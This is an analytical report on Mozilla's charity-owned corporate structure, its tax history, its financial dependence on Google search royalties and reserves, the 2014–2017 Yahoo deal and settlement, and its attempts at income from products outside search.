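# Mozilla's foundation-owned corporation as a precedent for mission-bound technology firms

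## What is Mozilla, and why does a charity own a software company?

Mozilla is a group of organisations in California, best known for Firefox, a free web browser. The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, heads the group and owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that makes Firefox, employs most of the engineers and signs the commercial contracts. Mozilla describes itself as a "hybrid organization" that combines non-profit and market strategies.

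The Corporation, founded in August 2005, is one of the technology industry's older mission-bound firms, meaning companies whose owner or charter commits them to putting a public purpose ahead of profit. For most of its history it has depended on payments from Google, which has made a rival browser, Chrome, since 2008. Newer firms with a public mission, including several AI developers, also depend on one very large partner, and Mozilla has two decades of experience with that kind of dependence.

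A browser is a program for opening web pages. Its browser engine turns a page's code into the text, pictures and buttons on the screen. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, is free to use, and its engine is called Gecko. A browser also has a box for typing searches, which go to its default search engine unless the user picks another. Search engines earn money from the advertisements beside their results. When a search comes from Firefox, the search company pays Mozilla a share of that advertising revenue, called a search royalty.

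### From Netscape to the Corporation

Mozilla's code came from Netscape, the company behind one of the first popular browsers. In 1998 Netscape decided to release the source code of Communicator, its browser suite, as open source, so that anyone could read, copy and change it. That February it set up the Mozilla Organization to coordinate the work. Netscape's parent, the internet provider AOL, later sharply reduced its involvement, and in July 2003 the project's leaders launched the Mozilla Foundation to continue the work without Netscape. AOL handed over hardware and intellectual property and gave $2 million over two years. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor gave $300,000.

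The Mozilla Foundation was a small charity with a modest budget when it released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. By the following August, search companies were already paying to be in the browser, and Mitchell Baker, then the Foundation's president, estimated that it was approaching a 10% market share. On 3 August the Mozilla Foundation (2005) announced that it had formed a wholly owned, taxable subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. Most of the staff moved to the new company. According to the Foundation's accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the Corporation would start with about 36 employees and the Foundation would keep three.

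The idea of a taxable subsidiary predates Firefox's success. The Mozilla Foundation's index of governance papers lists an exhibit on one in the foundation's original application for tax exemption. The tax authorities first ruled on that application in July 2004, months before Firefox 1.0.

### Why search income was awkward for a charity

A US charity that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pays no income tax on money it earns in pursuit of its charitable purpose. If it runs a business unrelated to that purpose, it owes tax on the profits, and it risks losing its exemption if the business grows too large. Some kinds of income, including royalties, are not taxed even when they have little to do with the charity's purpose.

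A search company's payments did not clearly belong to any one category in this scheme. They could count as part of spreading a free browser, which was the charity's purpose, or as royalties. They could also be fees for advertising space, in which case the Foundation was running an ordinary business and owed tax on the income.

When the Corporation opened, Baker explained that non-profit law was reasonably settled for museums, universities and traditional charities, but lawyers were still working out how it applied to a new kind of charity, one that distributed consumer software. The Foundation found it hard to know which relationships with companies were proper, how to structure them, and which ways of earning money suited a non-profit. Every commercial opportunity that Firefox's popularity brought raised those questions again.

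A taxable subsidiary avoids most of these problems. The company signs the contract, receives the money, deducts its costs and pays corporate tax on what remains, so nobody has to decide whether a search box serves a charitable purpose. The charity keeps control through its shares, and its own activities stay recognisably charitable. The FAQ gave as one reason for the change that the Foundation could pursue its goals and remain tax-exempt while the Corporation handled the revenue.

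In 2006, the Corporation's first full year, its income taxes came to $19.1 million, about 40% of Mozilla's surplus of $47.1 million, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2008). The Foundation held that search income counted as royalties, which a charity could receive tax-free. If that view was correct, moving the contracts to the Corporation raised Mozilla's tax bill considerably. So tax avoidance is a poor explanation of the structure. Baker's explanation, that the Foundation wanted legal certainty and room to do business, fits the numbers better.

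### The audit of the early search income

The new company could not help with income that the Foundation had already received. In 2004 the Foundation took in $4.42 million from search, 76% of its revenue, and paid no tax on it. According to The Register's *Firefox millions* (2008), the Foundation appealed to its charitable purpose on its tax return, arguing that the arrangement with a search provider helped to spread its browser and so made the internet more accessible. In the later accounts, the payments were instead treated as royalties.

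The Foundation had a legal opinion supporting the royalty argument, but in the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006), which cover 2005, management conceded that no direct authority existed on such payments to non-profits. Under an accounting rule that Mozilla adopted that year, an organisation may count on a tax position only if it judges that the position would more likely than not survive examination. Management could not reach that judgement, so it set aside $13.25 million, made up of $1.9 million for income before 2005, $11.3 million for 2005 and a little interest. Mozilla's net assets at the time were $29.9 million. The Foundation did accept that commissions from Amazon's affiliate programme were unrelated business income, and it booked $147,000 of tax on them.

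The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began examining the Foundation's 2004 and 2005 tax years in November 2007. In September 2008 it told the Foundation that it planned to ask its National Office how to classify the search revenue, and it later added 2006 and 2007 to the audit. Management reported in the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2009) that more than a year after the September 2008 notice, the IRS had given no substantive reply to the Foundation's arguments.

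The Foundation's status as a public charity was also in doubt. US law separates public charities, which draw on many supporters, from private foundations, which usually live on the money of one family or company. A charity automatically qualifies as public if the public supplies at least a third of its support. The Foundation fell short of that and relied on a looser test based on all the facts and circumstances, which is open to charities with public support above 10%. The Register attributed the IRS's interest in the exemption to Google's large share of the revenue. That may well be right, but in the accounts The Register was summarising, the Foundation mentioned only an inquiry and gave no reason for it. Failing the test would have cost the Foundation only about $100,000 in direct tax on its investment income.

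Both matters ended well for Mozilla. In May 2011 the IRS accepted the Foundation's returns for 2004 to 2007, public charity status included. In June 2012 the Foundation paid $1.5 million to settle the dispute over the search income, less than a tenth of the $16 million it had by then set aside, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2011. Baker (2012), in *Mozilla Foundation IRS Audit Now Closed*, welcomed the release of about $15 million for the Foundation's work. (Baker dated the start of the audit to 2008; the accounts have November 2007.)

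The small payment does not prove that the Foundation was right about royalties. The size of the reserve partly reflected a cautious accounting rule, and a settlement sets no precedent, so another charity with the same kind of income would still have had no ruling to rely on. The question had stopped mattering for Mozilla in August 2005, when the search contracts moved to the Mozilla Corporation, which paid tax on the income anyway.

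### The terms of 2005

The Foundation and the press coverage of the launch described the new company in terms meant to reassure volunteers, who had written much of the code and might have feared a sale. The legal documents, the Mozilla Foundation's *Articles of Incorporation of M. F. Technologies* (2005) and *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies*, are sparser. M. F. Technologies was the Corporation's original name. The table compares the announced terms with the contents of those two documents.

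| Subject | Terms announced in August 2005 | Original articles and bylaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | The Foundation holds 100% | One class of common stock, up to 1,000 shares; no clause reserves them for the Foundation |
| Outside shareholders | None, and no stock market listing | No bar on selling shares or issuing new ones |
| Stock options | None for employees | No clause |
| Dividends | None | No bar; the bylaws provide for fixing the date that decides who receives one |
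| Profits | All go back into Mozilla's work | No clause beyond a general statement of purpose |
| Trademarks | The Foundation keeps them and licenses them to the Corporation | No clause |

Full ownership is the main safeguard. As long as the Foundation holds every share, no investor can press for a higher return and no rival can buy a stake. The Corporation also gave its staff no stock options, which closed another route to a sale. Options at a typical start-up pay off when the firm lists or finds a buyer, so staff who hold them have a reason to want one or the other.

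Despite the promise about dividends, the Corporation paid one of $2.5 million in 2012, as recorded in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2012*. It went to the Foundation, the only shareholder, so the money stayed inside Mozilla and the promise held in spirit. In the FAQ, the Foundation had been more careful than the press, saying that all income would serve the Foundation's goals, whichever of the two bodies kept it.

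The trademarks matter because the code is free. Anyone may build a browser from Firefox's source code, but may use the Firefox name only under the Foundation's trademark policy. The name is one of the few valuable things Mozilla can withhold, and the charity owns it. The Corporation pays a yearly fee to use the Mozilla name under licence. The Foundation also kept authority over the open-source project, including who may add code to the shared repository.

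### Who appoints whom, and what the Manifesto adds

Under the bylaws, shareholders elect the Corporation's directors each year and can dismiss any or all of them without giving a reason. The Foundation is the only shareholder, so its board makes these decisions. The Corporation's directors choose its president and other officers. The Foundation can also amend the bylaws, and did so in October 2006 to change the clause on the number of directors (Mozilla Foundation, *Amendment No. 1 to Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation*, 2006).

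No one outside the Foundation oversees its board in the same way. The Foundation has no members, and its directors exercise all its powers, according to the bylaws transcribed in *Mozilla Foundation has no members*, a blogger's complaint on hacktivis.me that contributors have no vote. In a charity of this kind the directors ordinarily choose their own successors, so the structure depends on the judgement of a few people. The Foundation's five directors in August 2005 were Kapor, Baker, Brian Behlendorf, Joichi Ito and Brendan Eich. Baker also became president of the Corporation and one of its three directors, and Eich became its chief technical officer. This overlap was hardly surprising in a project with about 40 employees, but it made the Foundation a less independent check on the Corporation than the ownership chart suggests.

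The Corporation's articles allow it to conduct any lawful business, which is standard wording for a California company. Its bylaws are more specific and give its primary purpose as advancing the Foundation's objectives "of promoting choice and innovation on the Internet". The Corporation's own board can amend the bylaws too, but the Foundation can reverse the change and so has the final say over the purpose clause.

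The Mozilla Manifesto came later, in 2007, and lists ten principles that Mozilla considers critical if the internet is to keep serving the public good as well as commerce. The Mozilla Foundation's *About the Mozilla Corporation* presents these principles as the Corporation's guide. Neither the articles nor the original bylaws mention them, so the Manifesto is a public statement of intent. If the Corporation departed from it, enforcement would fall to the Foundation's board, which could replace the Corporation's directors. As Baker described it, every corporation tries to satisfy its shareholders, and this one's only shareholder wants a healthy web more than the highest possible revenue.

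These terms cover owners, staff, surpluses and purposes, but not customers. The nearest thing to a limit is the Mozilla Foundation's promise in the FAQ that the Corporation would pursue only revenue consistent with giving users the best possible experience. That restricts the kind of income the Corporation may seek, but not how much may come from one source. In 2005 about 95% of Mozilla's revenue came from a single contract with a search engine. A firm closed to every outside investor can still have a dominant payer, a customer or partner whose withdrawal would force it to shrink or close. The founders settled who could own the Corporation but left open who would supply its income and what that payer might get in return.

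## How does the Google search deal work, and how much of Mozilla rests on it?

Google paid the Mozilla Corporation about $486 million in 2024, or 71% of everything Mozilla took in. By then Mozilla had saved enough to keep going for about three years without that money.

### From a search to a royalty

Suppose someone types "running shoes" into Firefox's address bar. The words are not a web address, so Firefox sends them to the default search engine, which is Google in most countries, along with a short code that identifies the search as coming from Firefox. Google returns results with advertisements among them. If the user clicks on an advertisement, the advertiser pays Google, and Google pays Mozilla a percentage of what it earns from searches carrying the Firefox code.

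The royalty depends on the advertisements, as Search Engine Journal's *Firefox Earned Around $60 Million from Google in 2006* correctly reported. A search for a poem therefore probably earns Mozilla nothing, while a search for car insurance may earn it a good deal. ClickZ's *Google Search Box Earns Millions for Mozilla* incorrectly described the royalty as a fee for each search.

Mozilla's yearly income from a search engine is therefore roughly the product of three numbers:

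royalty = searches in Firefox × advertising revenue per search × Mozilla's percentage

Mozilla publishes none of the three in its accounts. They can move in different directions, so the royalty is a poor guide to Firefox's popularity. In 2006 search royalties rose by 22%, to $61.5 million, but *Beyond Sustainability* (Baker, 2007) noted that Firefox use had grown faster. Later, search income kept rising for years while Firefox lost ground to other browsers.

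In its 2008 accounts, the Mozilla Foundation explained that the search provider calculates the revenue from the provider's own activity. By 2014 the Foundation had broadened the description to payments based on what users do "or as contractually agreed to". That wording could include fixed or guaranteed payments, though the Foundation did not specify which contracts, if any, contained them.

Google seems to pay Mozilla about a month in arrears. At the end of 2023, Mozilla's largest customer owed it about $39 million, close to one month of that customer's payments. If Google stopped paying, Mozilla's cash receipts would fall within weeks.

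Mozilla has also had agreements with Bing, Yahoo, Yandex, Baidu, Amazon and eBay, among others, and it can earn royalties from a search engine that is only an option on the menu. But most people never change the default, so search companies pay far more to be the default than to be listed as an option.

### The contracts since 2004

The first Google contract dates from 2004, the year Firefox 1.0 was released, and was due to expire in November 2006. According to ITPro's *Mozilla heavily reliant on Google revenue*, it covered the Google search box in the toolbar and the customised Google page that new users saw when they opened Firefox.

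Before signing, Mozilla spent months talking to Google and Yahoo to make sure both understood that a search deal would be separate from the rest of its work, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2006 Financial FAQ*. The Foundation added that it did not vet its plans with Google and discussed only the parts of the browser that offered Google services, such as the start page and the warnings about fraudulent websites. Outsiders had little to check Mozilla's account against, since officials at both companies declined to give details of the partnership, as ClickZ reported.

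The two companies renewed the contract for two years, to November 2008, and then extended it to November 2011. Neither renewal seems to have been in much doubt. The Mozilla Foundation said in the FAQ that it might stay with Google or look at other partners when the contract ended in 2008, and that its savings gave it some flexibility.

Mozilla's search contract with Google expired in November 2011, and in early December the press was still calling the partnership's future uncertain. Later that month the two companies renewed it for three years. They kept the price confidential, but the technology journalist Kara Swisher reported that Google would pay almost $300 million a year after bidding against Microsoft and Yahoo.

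Mozilla's accounts support her claim. The Mozilla Foundation reported royalties of $306.1 million in 2013 and $323.3 million in 2014. About 90% of that, or roughly $275 million and $291 million, came from its main search contracts. Mozilla's total income had risen from $163.5 million in 2011 to $311 million in 2012, the first full year of the new contract. Nothing suggests that Firefox's users doubled their searching in a year, so most of the increase must have come from better terms.

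When that contract expired in November 2014, Mozilla made Yahoo its US default under a five-year deal. Mozilla ended that deal early and made Google the default again in November 2017. Neither Mozilla nor Google announced a price. The Mozilla Foundation's accounts for 2020, the year the 2017 contract was due to end, imply a payment of about $401 million.

In August 2020 Mozilla announced that it would cut about 250 jobs. Soon after, insiders told a reporter that the Google contract would run until 2023. The implied payment for 2021 was about $485 million, a fifth more than the year before. Better terms may explain the rise, but 2021 was also a very good year for online advertising, and a fixed percentage of higher advertising revenue would also have increased the payment.

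Little is publicly known about the length or price of the current deal. Google's payments did not drop after 2023, so the companies must have renewed it. In September 2025, the judge in the US antitrust case against Google barred it from exclusive search deals for six years but let it keep paying browser makers, including Mozilla.

### How much of the income comes from Google

Mozilla has to disclose in its accounts how much it depends on a single payer, but it identifies that payer only as "a search engine provider" or, more recently, "one customer". The payer is known to be Google. In the 2006 FAQ, the Mozilla Foundation did not dispute the figure when it answered a question about Google supplying over 85% of its revenue.

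The table gives the stated share for selected years, with dollar amounts in millions. The last two columns are calculated from the audited figures.

| Year | Total income | Spending | Main payer's stated share | Share of what | Implied payment | Part of total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 66.8 | 19.8 | 85% | Revenue | 57 | 85% |
| 2008 | 78.6 | 49.4 | 91% | Revenue, base unclear | 72 to 76 | 91% to 97% |
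| 2014 | 329.6 | 317.8 | 90% | Royalties (Google, then Yahoo from December) | 291 | 88% |
| 2020 | 496.9 | 438.8 | 86% | Contracts with customers | 401 | 81% |
| 2021 | 600.7 | 340.0 | 83% | Contracts with customers | 485 | 81% |
| 2023 | 653.0 | 496.7 | 85% | Contracts with customers | 476 | 73% |
| 2024 | 680.4 | 588 | 86% | Contracts with customers | 486 | 71% |

The stated shares are not comparable across the whole period because Mozilla changed the base for the percentage. The Mozilla Foundation gave the 2006 figure as a share of "revenue", and it makes sense as a share of all income. The Foundation put the 2007 share at 94%, but 94% of total income would be $70.6 million, more than the $70.0 million Mozilla received in royalties of every kind, so the Foundation must have used a narrower base. The base for 2008 is also uncertain, and investment losses pushed total income below royalties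 that year, so the table gives a range.

Since 2020 the base has been clearer, but people often misread it. The 2024 accounts put one customer at 86% of revenue from contracts with customers, an accounting category that leaves out investment returns and donations. Many summaries turn this into 86% of all revenue, which would mean that Google paid $585 million. The correct sum starts from the three kinds of income that customers paid for:

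- royalties: $498.2 million
- subscriptions and advertising: $66.4 million
- other revenue: $0.9 million

Together they total $565.5 million, and 86% of that is about $486 million. Mozilla's total income was $680.4 million, so Google supplied about 71% of it. Applying the 86% to total income overstates Google's payment by roughly $100 million.

In its annual public report, Mozilla (2025) gives another figure, $658.5 million of "Firefox related income" in 2024. This is $93 million more than all revenue from customers, so it must include something else, perhaps returns on the Corporation's investments. Mozilla does not define the term there, so the figure cannot be used to work out Google's share.

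Google's share of Mozilla's total income fell by ten percentage points between 2021 and 2024, but most of that drop was not progress towards independence. As a share of what customers pay, Google's part rose slightly, from 83% to 86%. Income from subscriptions and advertising fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $66.4 million in 2024.

The main change was in the return on Mozilla's savings. The Mozilla Foundation lost about $10 million on its investments in 2022, after interest and dividends, and gained about $71 million in 2023. These savings now make Mozilla less dependent on next year's payment from Google, but they came largely from earlier search royalties, and much of that money was from Google.

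The other search engines contribute little. If everything the largest customer paid in 2024 was royalties, the rest together paid about $12 million.

### How long the reserves would last

Mozilla has treated its savings as protection from the beginning. In the 2006 FAQ the Mozilla Foundation called its cash reserve a form of insurance against the loss of income, and said that it would keep enough to have flexibility in decisions about its products. One way to measure that insurance is in years of cover, meaning reserves divided by the yearly gap between spending and the income left if the dominant payer stopped paying:

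years of cover = reserves ÷ (yearly spending − remaining income)

Mozilla spent $588 million in 2024 and ended the year with $1,389 million in cash and investments. Without Google's $486 million, its income would have been about $194 million, which is $394 million less than it spent. Its cash and investments would cover a gap of that size each year for about 3.5 years.

That estimate is somewhat generous, because roughly $100 million of the remaining income came from investments, and those returns would shrink as Mozilla spent its savings. Without any investment income, the gap is close to $500 million and the savings would last 2.8 years. Under these assumptions, the true figure lies between the two estimates.

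The assumptions are crude, and they do not all err in the same direction. The calculation assumes that Google stops paying overnight, that no other search company pays to replace it as the default search engine, and that Mozilla cuts no costs. In practice, Mozilla would find at least some replacement income and would certainly cut costs, so it could survive longer.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that Mozilla could turn every investment into cash at its book value. At the end of 2023 the Mozilla Foundation held $283.5 million, more than a fifth of its financial assets, in what it called alternatives, and it valued nearly all of these using estimates not confirmed by market prices. It might have to wait for that money or accept less. Managers who wanted Mozilla to survive would also start closing projects before the money ran out.

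How long Mozilla's reserves would last without its main search contract has varied a great deal. The same calculation gives 6.6 years for 2006, when Mozilla was small and spent less than a third of its income. By 2014 it was spending nearly all of its income and had only $228 million in financial assets, which would have run out about ten months after losing the contract. The figure was 2.4 years in 2020 and 4.6 in 2021, after Mozilla had cut its spending by almost a quarter.

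It has fallen since, even though the reserves have grown by a third, because spending rose by about 70% between 2021 and 2024 while Google's payments stayed flat. Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026. With everything else as it was in 2024, that would bring the cover down to about three years. (Some of the planned spending is investment in start-ups, which may not count as an expense in the accounts, so the comparison is rough.)

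In three years, Mozilla could negotiate with another search engine or shrink in an orderly way, but it probably could not build a new business that earns half a billion dollars a year. Its subscriptions and advertising together have yet to bring in a sixth of that.

### Why Google pays a rival

In 2004 Google and Mozilla did not compete. Microsoft's Internet Explorer came with Windows and dominated the market, and Microsoft was building its own search engine. If nearly everyone reached the web through Internet Explorer, Microsoft could send their searches wherever it liked. A popular independent browser reduced that risk for Google, which promoted Firefox on YouTube as well as paying for searches.

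Google launched Chrome on 2 September 2008 and stopped promoting Firefox. Days earlier, news had come out that Google was extending its search contract with Mozilla for three years. Google surely knew that it was about to release a browser, so it must have judged that Firefox's searches were worth buying even from a company it would soon compete with.

Chrome also gave Google a reason to want fewer people using Firefox. Google owes no browser maker a royalty on searches in Chrome, so when a Firefox user moves to Chrome and keeps searching with Google, Google keeps all of the advertising revenue. It still has a reason to pay Mozilla for searches by people who use Firefox.

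Firefox's share of the browser market rose from about 10% in August 2005 to a peak near 30% in 2009, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Chrome overtook Firefox in late 2011. *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts Firefox's more recent share between 2.5% and 6%, depending on how it is measured.

Estimates of Firefox's recent share vary widely, partly because some cover only desktop computers and others include phones, where few people use Firefox. Mozilla reports about 200 million monthly users, or about 3% of the six billion or so people online. This rough check suggests that the share is towards the lower end of the estimates. At that user count, Google pays about $2.40 a year for each monthly Firefox user.

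The simplest explanation for the payments is that the searches are worth more than they cost. For this to hold, it is not enough that Google earns more from Firefox searches than it pays out, since many Firefox users would search with Google anyway. Suppose that advertisements on Firefox searches earn Google an amount *A* each year, that Google pays Mozilla a share *s*, and that a fraction *k* of those searches would still reach Google, free of charge, if another engine were the default. With the deal Google keeps (1 − *s*)*A*. Without it Google keeps *kA*. The deal is profitable when

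*s* < 1 − *k*

Google gains from the deal as long as the share of revenue it gives Mozilla is smaller than the share of searches it would lose without the deal. If 60% of the searches would come to Google regardless, any royalty below 40% of the revenue leaves Google better off. Mozilla's percentage is not in its accounts, so outsiders cannot use them to check this condition, but it does not look hard to meet.

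Google also benefits from keeping searches away from Microsoft. Search engines improve by learning from what people type and click, so losing the default to a rival would cost Google some revenue and make the rival slightly better. That would justify paying more than the traffic alone is worth. Mozilla got a much higher price in the 2011 renewal, when Microsoft and Yahoo were also bidding. This is consistent with Google paying extra to hold Microsoft back, but doesn't prove it, because any bidder has to beat the next-best offer, whatever its motive.

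Some suspect that Google keeps Firefox alive so that it can point to an independent browser when antitrust regulators complain about its power. The motive is plausible. If the suspicion is correct, the payments would not need to follow Firefox's traffic very closely, and Google should be willing to overpay as the browser shrinks.

Recent figures offer little support for this. Google's search advertising revenue grew by about a third between 2021 and 2024, from $149 billion to $198 billion, while its implied payment to Mozilla hardly changed. A percentage of the revenue from a shrinking share of searches would produce roughly that pattern. A guaranteed minimum is still possible, and Google could overpay without much trouble, since the whole payment is about a quarter of one percent of its search revenue.

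Google's behaviour in 2014 also fits poorly with the idea that it paid Mozilla for legal protection. If Google had needed Firefox for that, it would have been reluctant to let the US default go, although Yahoo's money did keep Mozilla alive in the meantime. The payments have also worked badly as protection. When the US government sued Google in 2020, it complained about exactly this kind of deal, in which Google pays browser and device makers to be their default search engine. Google may still have hoped for some protection, especially in the earlier years, but the value of the searches and the competition for them are enough to explain what it paid.

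## Could Mozilla replace Google's money?

Mozilla has tried to replace Google's money in two ways. In 2014 it sold the default search position in the United States to Yahoo, which paid more than Google had offered, but the deal lasted only three of its planned five years. Mozilla has also built or bought products that earn money outside search, but none has come close to replacing the search royalties.

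### Why Mozilla chose Yahoo in 2014

As Google's contract ran out in 2014, Google and Yahoo both made offers for the next one. On 4 November a Mozilla executive, Dixon-Thayer (2014), emailed the chief executive, Chris Beard, updated slides for the board. The slides later became evidence in the US antitrust case against Google. The table summarizes their arguments.

| | Google | Yahoo |
| --- | --- | --- |
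| Users | Users prefer it and know it; best search performance worldwide | Users do not currently prefer it; little presence abroad; a chance to design features for Firefox users |
| Mission | Supports Google's dominance; Mozilla stays dependent | Independence from Google; more competition in search |
| Money | Largest revenue share Google had yet offered; three years; no guarantee | High guarantee; five years |
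| Risks | Mozilla would have to focus on search volume | Few options if the deal failed; Google might target Mozilla more aggressively |

Management listed no mission-related argument for Google, and no argument against it from the users' point of view.

The court's copy of the slides leaves out the sums, but Baker gave them in 2022 in testimony for the same case. Yahoo agreed to pay at least $375 million a year, and Google had offered $276 million, according to Mezha.Media, citing a Bloomberg report. Yahoo's offer was about 36% higher and worth almost $1.9 billion over five years. It was also safer, because Yahoo guaranteed a high minimum, while Google offered a share of revenue with no minimum. The $276 million was therefore presumably a forecast.

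In its announcement, *New Search Strategy for Firefox*, Mozilla said its main consideration was its values of choice and independence, and that every option had come with better financial terms than before. It dropped the single global default search engine. Yahoo became the default in the US and Yandex in Russia, while Baidu remained the default in China. Google stayed available as an alternative and continued to supply Firefox's location service and its warnings about dangerous websites.

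The announcement did not mention that Yahoo had offered about $100 million a year more than Google. But the stated reasons were real. Management made the same arguments about Google's dominance in the slides, which it wrote for directors rather than the public. *Google Failed To Show Effective "Competition For The Contract"*, a post-trial filing by the US government, cited those slides as evidence that Mozilla chose Yahoo partly to build up a competitor to Google. Yahoo both suited the mission and offered more money, so we can't tell from this choice whether Mozilla would have given up money to become less dependent on Google.

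Mozilla knew that Yahoo's search engine was the weak point. Two days before the announcement, Petitt (2014), a Mozilla employee, wrote to Baker that Mozilla had spent a lot of time making sure the version for Firefox users would differ dramatically from the existing one. Yahoo promised to respect Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets users ask websites not to track them. According to Baker, it also agreed to show fewer advertisements.

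### Yahoo's sale and the exit clause

The contract gave Mozilla unusually generous protection in case Yahoo was sold. Fortune (2016), citing the technology site Recode, reported that a clause let Mozilla leave if it did not want to work with Yahoo's new owner and still collect $375 million a year. Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive, reportedly accepted the clause because she did not believe anyone would buy the company.

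Bloomberg described a narrower right, which required Mozilla to show that the change of control had damaged its brand and its users' experience of search. Computerworld noted that press reports also differed on whether the new owner owed the full $375 million each year or only the difference between that sum and whatever Mozilla got from a new partner.

The telecoms company Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017 and put it into a subsidiary called Oath. In a statement that December, Mozilla (2017) said it had spent months asking Yahoo and its new owner for assurances about its brand, the quality of search and the content shown to users. When it did not get them, it ended the contract, and in November it made Google the default search engine again in the US, Canada, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Yahoo and Oath sued on 1 December, claiming that Mozilla had ended the contract improperly, and Fortune (2017) reported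 Mozilla's countersuit within the week.

The two sides settled in September 2019 without disclosing the terms, but the sum appeared in Mozilla's accounts for that year, which listed $338 million under a new line called "other revenue". *Mozilla reports $338M revenue spike from settlement over Yahoo contract* attributed the money to Yahoo and Verizon because two Mozilla executives had described the year's remaining income as excluding a one-time litigation settlement.

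When Mozilla left, the contract had about two years to run and would have paid about $750 million more. Mozilla got 45% of that, which could be a compromise over the full sum. It could also be the entire difference between what the contract would have paid and what Google paid over those two years, if Google was paying about $206 million a year for the same countries.

For three years, the Yahoo deal entitled Mozilla to about $100 million a year more than Google had offered. With the settlement, the total advantage comes to roughly $635 million before tax and legal costs. If Google's offer covered more countries than Yahoo's, the real advantage was larger, because Mozilla could sell search rights in the other countries separately. The $635 million excludes whatever Mozilla lost when people stopped using Firefox.

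The settlement also covered the cost of going back to Google. Mozilla's search royalties fell from $539 million in 2017 to $429 million in 2018 and $451 million in 2019, according to gHacks' *Mozilla's revenue jumped to 828 million U.S. Dollar in 2019*. Over 2018 and 2019, Mozilla received $198 million less than it would have at the 2017 level.

### How much did users dislike Yahoo search?

Mozilla has often blamed Yahoo's search engine for driving people away from Firefox, usually when it had something to gain by saying so.

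In its 2017 countersuit, Mozilla alleged that Yahoo had failed to invest in its search engine as promised, and that this was a significant factor in Firefox's decline, according to passages quoted by Above the Law. If Bloomberg described the exit clause correctly, Mozilla had to show this kind of damage to collect hundreds of millions of dollars.

In testimony recorded in 2022, Baker said of the Yahoo deal, "That bet failed," and added that the search experience Yahoo gave Firefox users had deteriorated. Google's lawyers played the recording at the antitrust trial in 2023, according to Slashdot's *Mozilla's 'Failed' Bet on Yahoo Takes Spotlight in Google Trial*. Verizon had already paid when Baker testified, so Mozilla had no claim left to protect, but Google was again its dominant payer.

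In 2025 Eric Muhlheim, the Corporation's finance chief, told the same court that users had abandoned Firefox during the Yahoo years, PPC Land reported. Mozilla also cited the episode in a brief opposing a ban on Google's payments to browser makers.

Mozilla's testimony may be true even though Mozilla is an interested party. The best support for its account is a set of board slides from November 2014, when Mozilla had no lawsuit to win. They show that management already believed users preferred Google and didn't currently want Yahoo.

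How many people left because of Yahoo is much less certain. Firefox had been losing ground to Chrome for years before the switch, and it went on losing users long after Google returned. In June 2026 it was still shedding millions a month, according to TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026). To blame Yahoo for the losses between 2014 and 2017, one would need to know how many people would have left anyway. (Mozilla's later study of a switch to Bing, which figured in the antitrust case, comes closer to a proper test.)

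Users who disliked Yahoo could also make Google the default again in a few clicks, without changing browsers. Mozilla kept those users, but Yahoo lost their searches while still owing its guaranteed payment. That gave Yahoo a reason to earn more from the remaining searches, most obviously by showing more advertisements. This may be why Yahoo, according to Baker, broke its promise to show fewer. The guarantee made the deal safe for Mozilla, but it may also have helped make Yahoo's search product worse.

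Mozilla complained in the countersuit that its revenue from Yahoo "never met expectations". The contract had a reported minimum of $375 million a year, so Mozilla had presumably hoped to earn well above that.

### Could Mozilla do it again?

The Yahoo deal shows that Mozilla could leave its main source of revenue and survive, and that having a second serious bidder was worth about $100 million a year. It is weak evidence that Mozilla could do the same today.

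Mozilla would first have to find another bidder. Yahoo's offer came from a new chief executive who wanted to rebuild the company's search business and promised, in Baker's words, "to make a big bet on us". Yahoo had no complete search engine of its own and got most of its results from Microsoft's Bing. Among companies that run a full search engine in English, only Google and Microsoft could plausibly pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Baker testified that more competition in search "would help us", according to MobileSyrup's *Mozilla CEO called Firefox's switch to Yahoo search a 'failed' bet*.

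Mozilla can't do much to create that competition. The US government argued in its post-trial filing that Firefox accounts for too little of the search market for its traffic alone to sustain a strong competitor. Firefox also has fewer users whose searches it can sell than it had in 2014.

More than half of Mozilla's gain also came from the exit clause. After the news coverage in 2017, any company would think carefully before agreeing to a similar one.

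The 20% fall in royalties in 2018 may show that Mozilla was a weak negotiator once it needed Google back, but the exit clause makes this uncertain. If Verizon owed the difference between $375 million and the new partner's payment, every extra dollar from Google would have saved Verizon a dollar, and Mozilla would have gained nothing from bargaining hard over the first two years' payments.

The switch also did not make Mozilla less dependent on search. In 2017, search royalties made up $539 million of its $562 million in income, or 96%. Mozilla had replaced one dominant payer with another that was, for a time, less reliable.

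### Products outside search

The alternative was to sell something else. Mozilla reports subscription and advertising revenue as one figure. The table compares it, in millions of dollars, with royalties, nearly all of which come from search.

| Year | Royalties | Subscriptions and advertising | Second as a share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 451 | 14 | 3% |
| 2020 | 441 | 24 | 5% |
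| 2022 | 510 | 76 | 13% |
| 2023 | 495 | 65 | 12% |
| 2024 | 498 | 66 | 12% |

The new income grew quickly for three years and then stopped growing.

**Firefox OS**, an operating system for cheap smartphones built on web technology, was the most ambitious attempt. The first phones went on sale in 2013. Mozilla's accounts do not show its cost separately, but total spending on software development rose from $103 million in 2011 to $213 million in 2014, and Firefox OS must explain part of the increase. Google was already giving Android to phone makers for free, and people wanted the apps their friends used, many of which did not run on Firefox OS. In December 2015, Mozilla announced that it would stop offering the phones through mobile networks. It then tried to adapt the system for other connected devices, but dissolved the team doing that work in February 2017 and laid off about 50 people.

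**Pocket** was an app for saving articles to read later. Mozilla bought the company behind it in February 2017. Pocket sold a premium subscription and supplied the recommended stories on Firefox's new tab page, where advertisers could pay for a place. Mozilla closed the app in July 2025, saying people had changed how they save and read things online.

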